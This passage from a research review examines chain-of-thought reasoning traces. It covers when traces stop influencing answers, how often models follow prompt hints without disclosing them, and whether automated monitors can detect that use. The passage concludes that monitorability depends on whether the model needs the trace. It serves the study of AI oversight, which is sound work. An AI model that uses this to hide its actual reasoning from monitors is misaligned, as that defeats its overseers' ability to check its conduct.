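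The boundary's position depended mostly on the model. Across four tests of mathematics, logic and science, Gemma 4 often reached it after 13–23% of the tokens, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43–68%. At those rates, a 1,000-token trace would contain 770 to 870 tokens after the boundary in Gemma 4 and 320 to 570 in GPT-OSS-20B. Total length alone therefore doesn't show how much of a trace comes after the boundary.

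Scalena and colleagues contrast this with Boppana and colleagues' finding in *Reasoning Theater* that difficulty matters most. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because Scalena and colleagues excluded traces where the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, and Boppana and colleagues found the most performative text in those cases.

Some of the text before the boundary records real changes of answer. On MATH-500, GPT-OSS-20B's traces were about 690 tokens long when the model had first been confident of a different answer, and about 310 when it went straight to the final one. A longer trace may therefore mean that the model considered more answers, although harder problems could produce both the extra answers and the extra length.

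Cutting a trace shows whether the model needs the removed text, but not whether it would ignore that text if it were left in. To test the latter, Scalena and colleagues changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's traces on AIME 2025 by up to 5 in either direction. In one condition they kept only the text up to the boundary and changed numbers there. In the other they kept the whole trace and changed only numbers after the boundary.

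| Share of numbers changed | Same answer, changes before the boundary | Same answer, changes after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Text after the boundary is often unnecessary, but it sometimes affects the answer. Scalena and colleagues conclude that it has little or no influence, yet 28% of the answers changed when half the numbers in it were changed. Their comparison with changes made before the boundary also exaggerates the difference between the two parts. When the later numbers were changed, the model still had an intact derivation from before the boundary, whereas when the earlier numbers were changed, it had no later text in which it might have caught the errors.

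### The last steps of short traces

Ye and colleagues looked for a similar point by introducing errors. They replaced one step of a trace with an incorrect one, such as "15 × 2 = 32", removed everything after it, and measured how far the model's preference for the right answer fell. If the right answer led by 10 units with the intact trace and by 2 with the error, the drop would be 80%. They repeated this at each position and defined the "reasoning horizon" as the point beyond which the steps have little or negative effect.

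They place this horizon at 70–85% of the trace for three models on three tasks. The individual results vary more widely:

| Task | Steps in the trace | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School word problems | 8 | Step 6 (75%) | Step 5 (63%) | Step 6 (75%) |
| Matching brackets | 12 | Step 11 (92%) | Step 11 (92%) | Step 9 (75%) |
| Logic with invented words | 16 | Step 16 (100%) | Step 16 (100%) | Step 11 (69%) |

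The average is 82%, but only three of the nine values lie between 70% and 85%. In two cases the horizon is the last step, so no text comes after it. The value for Gemma-2-9B on brackets is puzzling, because Ye and colleagues say they included only questions the model answered correctly, yet they report an accuracy of zero on that task.

They acknowledge that a small drop may mean either that the model makes little use of the step or that the earlier steps are already enough for the answer. The step was unnecessary in both cases, but the model would ignore a correction made there only in the first. All three models were ordinary instruction-tuned models writing at most 16 steps, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to reasoning models whose traces run to thousands of tokens.

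Accuracy is a poor measure of how much a model depends on its trace. On the logic task, Gemma-2-9B answered 99% of the questions correctly, yet false steps in the trace made it more confident in the right answer. Ye and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had computed the answer without the trace, and that the trace then interfered.

### Confidence during the trace

In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim and colleagues used forced answers to track a model's confidence in its final answer from step to step, a record they call a confidence trajectory. A rising trajectory suggests the trace steered the model towards the answer, while a flat, high one suggests the model already favoured it.

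Models trained on R1's outputs changed their initial answer in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for instruction-tuned models and 24% for models trained to reason by reinforcement learning. In the models trained on R1's outputs, confidence often jumped near the end of the trace, frequently at the last step. Lewis-Lim and colleagues conclude that these models needed the whole trace. But the last step often states the conclusion, and a model asked for an answer right after it may just repeat it. Boppana and colleagues also found that probes predicted the final answers of such models better than answers forced by interrupting the trace did, possibly because the interruption puts a small model in an unfamiliar situation. Forced answers may therefore make these models seem to settle later than they do.

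When prompts contained hints, these trajectories showed the two mismatches between disclosure and causal dependence noted earlier. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's answers to common-sense questions depended on traces that left out the hint, while QwQ-32B's traces on science questions credited a hint that had probably already decided the answer. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's trajectories rose similarly whether or not the trace credited the hint, so a trajectory's shape doesn't show whether the trace discloses the hint.

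A flat trajectory shows only that the trace QwQ-32B wrote didn't change its answer. A different trace, such as one that argued against the hint, might have lowered the model's confidence.

### Tasks that require the text

The results so far concern text that a model could often do without, but traces are more informative when the model needs them to do the task. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes tests in which the organisation, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, gave models clues to questions they couldn't otherwise answer. When a model needed a trace to use a clue, the trace almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that use.

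This fits the view of the trace as working memory, which a model needs when a calculation is too long for one pass through its layers. Emmons and colleagues (2025) therefore distinguish traces that serve as computation from traces that justify an answer the model already has. To test this, they gave Gemini models simple hints that stated a wrong option and complex hints that required the model to calculate the wrong option. The models often followed simple hints without disclosing them, but rarely did so with complex ones.

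Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, repeated the test on eleven models from six families. For each model, they used 60 GPQA questions that it could usually answer without a hint, since a model that doesn't know the answer may be more willing to follow one. Their main measure is

excess = share of answers that follow the hint without disclosing it − share that pick the same option with no hint

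If 20% of answers follow the hint without disclosing it and 3% would have matched it anyway, the excess is 0.17. With simple hints, the excess was positive in all eleven models, ranging from 0.03 in GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron 3 to 0.38 in GPT-5.5. With complex hints, it was close to zero in most models and fell to 0.05 in GPT-5.5. The clearest exception was Qwen3.5-122B at 0.17, but that model received a different type of complex hint. Claude Opus 4.8 still often followed complex hints, and its traces disclosed nearly all of those cases.

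Most models also followed complex hints less often, so the fall in the excess doesn't by itself show that disclosure improved. They may have been unable to work out the hint, or less likely to follow it once they had to reason about it, and Dhoot and colleagues can't tell which. Better evidence comes from the cases where a model did follow the hint. Almost every model left a smaller share of these undisclosed when the hint was complex, though there were few such cases.

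The rule for disclosure also changed between the two conditions. The judge counted a simple hint as disclosed if the trace referred to the supplied answer or relied on it, and a complex hint as disclosed if the trace carried out the calculation. A trace could pass the second test without giving the hint as the reason for the answer. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the calculation is visible than that the model explains why it did the calculation.

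### Why need is a better indicator than length

Dhoot and colleagues measured how much a model needs a trace to work out a hint:

need = accuracy with a trace − accuracy when forced to answer immediately

Suppose a model writes traces of about 3,000 tokens on each of two tasks and gets 95% right on both. Without a trace, it gets 92% right on the first task and 30% on the second. The model therefore needed the trace for at least 65 of every 95 right answers on the second task, but possibly for as few as 3 on the first. Although the traces are equally long, only the second task gives good reason to expect that they contain the work behind most of the right answers.

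Whether trace length is a useful signal depends on whether the model needs text to carry out the behaviour the reader wants to detect. A model may need 5,000 tokens to solve a physics problem but none to copy option C from a tag in the prompt. Its trace can then be long because the physics is hard, yet never mention the tag. Most of the hints in Chen and colleagues' tests state the option outright, so the model can use them without writing anything about them. In such tests, length can reflect the work on the question without being evidence of how the model used the hint.

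Models also differ in how much they need a trace. Dhoot and colleagues tested models on five types of calculation at three levels of difficulty. With a trace, nearly every model could do nearly all of them. Without one, most models could still solve the logic puzzles, but GPT-OSS-120B could not do so reliably. When models had to multiply two large numbers and find the remainder after dividing by 4, the trace raised accuracy by 0.44 to 0.56 in GPT-5.5 but by at most 0.12 in Claude Opus 4.8. Longer numbers don't necessarily make this task harder, because only the last two digits of each affect the remainder. How complex a task looks is therefore an unreliable guide to whether a model needs to write out its work.

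Models usually wrote out the calculation even when they could do it without a trace. The rate of following a hint without mentioning it never exceeded 0.30 for any combination of model and calculation, and across these combinations, need for a trace and disclosure were uncorrelated. Dhoot and colleagues suggest that training has made writing out the work a habit. If so, further training could weaken the habit, whereas a model that can't do a calculation in one pass has to write down some form of it.

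Text that a model doesn't need can still affect its answer. Dhoot and colleagues tested OLMo-3-32B with simple hints on 100 general-knowledge questions. The fully trained model could copy the hinted option without writing any text, but writing a trace made it less likely to do so. It followed the hint in 19% of cases when it had to answer immediately and in 7% when it could write a trace first, after subtracting the rate at which it chose the same options without a hint.

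Measuring how much a model needs its trace requires a separate test in which the same model answers without one. Trace length can't replace this test, even when the trace is very long. Because need depends on both the model and the task, a result for one model doesn't apply to another, and developers would have to repeat the test as models learn to do more in a single pass.
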